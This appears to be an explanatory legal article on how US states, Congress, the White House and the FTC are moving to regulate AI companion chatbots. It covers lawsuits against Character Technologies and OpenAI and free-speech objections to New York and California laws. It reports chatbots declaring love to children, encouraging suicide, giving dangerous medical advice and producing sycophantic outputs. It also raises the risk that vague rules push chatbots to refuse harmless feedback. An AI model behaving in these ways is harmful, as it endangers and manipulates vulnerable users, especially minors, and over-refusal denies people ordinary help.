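President Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress want to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When the proposal returned that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

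In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicted with federal law or the Constitution. The task force had not sued any state by early April 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

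The order also asked for draft federal legislation to override state AI laws, but said the draft should not displace state protections for children. Companion laws are therefore safer than most from being overridden, at least where they protect minors. The exception does not clearly cover rules for adults, such as New York's required notices every three hours, and it does not bind the task force. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that Trump was still warning states not to regulate AI when Hochul signed New York's second law.

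### Suing over claims of safety

Attorneys general acted before the new laws were in place. Every state has a consumer-protection statute against deceptive business practices, and most have used such statutes for decades against companies that misdescribe their products.

A company might tell parents that its app is safe for 13-year-olds while the app's characters regularly declare their love to children of that age. Even if those declarations are lawful speech, the state can use them in a deception case as evidence that the company's safety claim was false. It has to prove that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to prove that the characters' words were obscene, that anyone at the company intended them, or that they caused a particular death.

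The theory probably avoids Section 230. It also weakens the free-speech defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980) that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

Kentucky's case against Character Technologies, filed in January 2026, shows how a state can use a company's safety features as evidence against it. The *Complaint* describes a tool from March 2025 that told parents how long their child spent with each character but not what they discussed. A child could reportedly get around it by changing the email address on the account. Kentucky also quotes the co-founder Noam Shazeer, who said on a podcast in January 2023 that he liked to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". Because of its date, the remark is weaker evidence about safety promises that the company made later.

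Kentucky alleges unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. The unfairness claim concerns how the product treats children, regardless of what the company said about it, so the company can again argue that the state is punishing speech. The deception claim is safer for the state, but it gives companies a reason to promise less, since a service that never claimed to be safe would be harder to accuse of lying. California's new law reduces that incentive by requiring operators that admit children to publish a child safety policy, which prosecutors can compare with what the chatbot does.

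Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, each in its own state court. The eight states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and support for paranoid beliefs. They also object to how OpenAI collects children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

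Some of the states' claims about misstatements look stronger than others. The states say OpenAI broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which a court can check against the company's records. They also attack its description of ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", but OpenAI can answer that this is puffery, vague praise that no reasonable customer treats as a factual promise. The claim about the 12+ and 13+ age ratings is weaker than the first but stronger than the second, because a parent might well read a rating as a statement that the app is suitable for a child of that age.

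Nine state courts may now rule differently on much the same facts, which gives OpenAI a reason to settle. Many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled with attorneys general in August 2026. Any penalties would normally go to the states, so injured families would still have to sue separately unless a court or settlement provided money for them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices, has moved more slowly. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test their companions and protect children. The orders were for an industry study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings.

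In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to Character Technologies and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned of possible civil and criminal liability. Even if no case follows, a company that received the letter would find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the danger. But such a general warning would prove little about any one persona.

### Free speech and vagueness

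A law about safeguards can still restrict speech. Eugene Volokh objects that emotional manipulation is not unique to chatbots, because "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative". He cites *Romeo and Juliet*, which romanticizes teenage suicide.

Matthew Bergman, who represented Megan Garcia, finds it repugnant to suggest that a child has a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator." His objection is a good one for sexual conversation, where the law already allows stricter rules for minors, including age checks. It applies less to flattery or opinions. In *Brown*, the video game case, the Supreme Court refused to let California create a new category of unprotected speech for children.

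The notices are probably the easiest rules to defend, because courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, such as "this is an AI." California's risk assessments are more open to challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked another California law that made online services assess whether children might see harmful content, because it forced the services to give opinions and pushed them to censor. California can reply that SB 1119 requires a company to assess the dangers of its own product, not articles and videos that other people made, but that difference may not be enough if the product's output is protected speech.

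New York's law is more vulnerable to the objection that it is vague, which is a stronger objection when a law restricts speech. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether her poem is any good and it answers "I love the second verse", it may have expressed a personal opinion, implied an emotion and flattered her. A company afraid of a $25,000 penalty might make the chatbot refuse to comment on the poem.

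California's wording would probably allow that reply, because one compliment is not disproportionate to a request for feedback. California also requires operators to take only "reasonable measures", so an operator can make an occasional mistake without breaking the law. New York's act, as published by the New York State Senate, provides for rulemaking, so regulations could define the disputed terms before anyone pays a penalty. But the prohibitions begin on 1 January 2027, only nine weeks after Hochul signed them.
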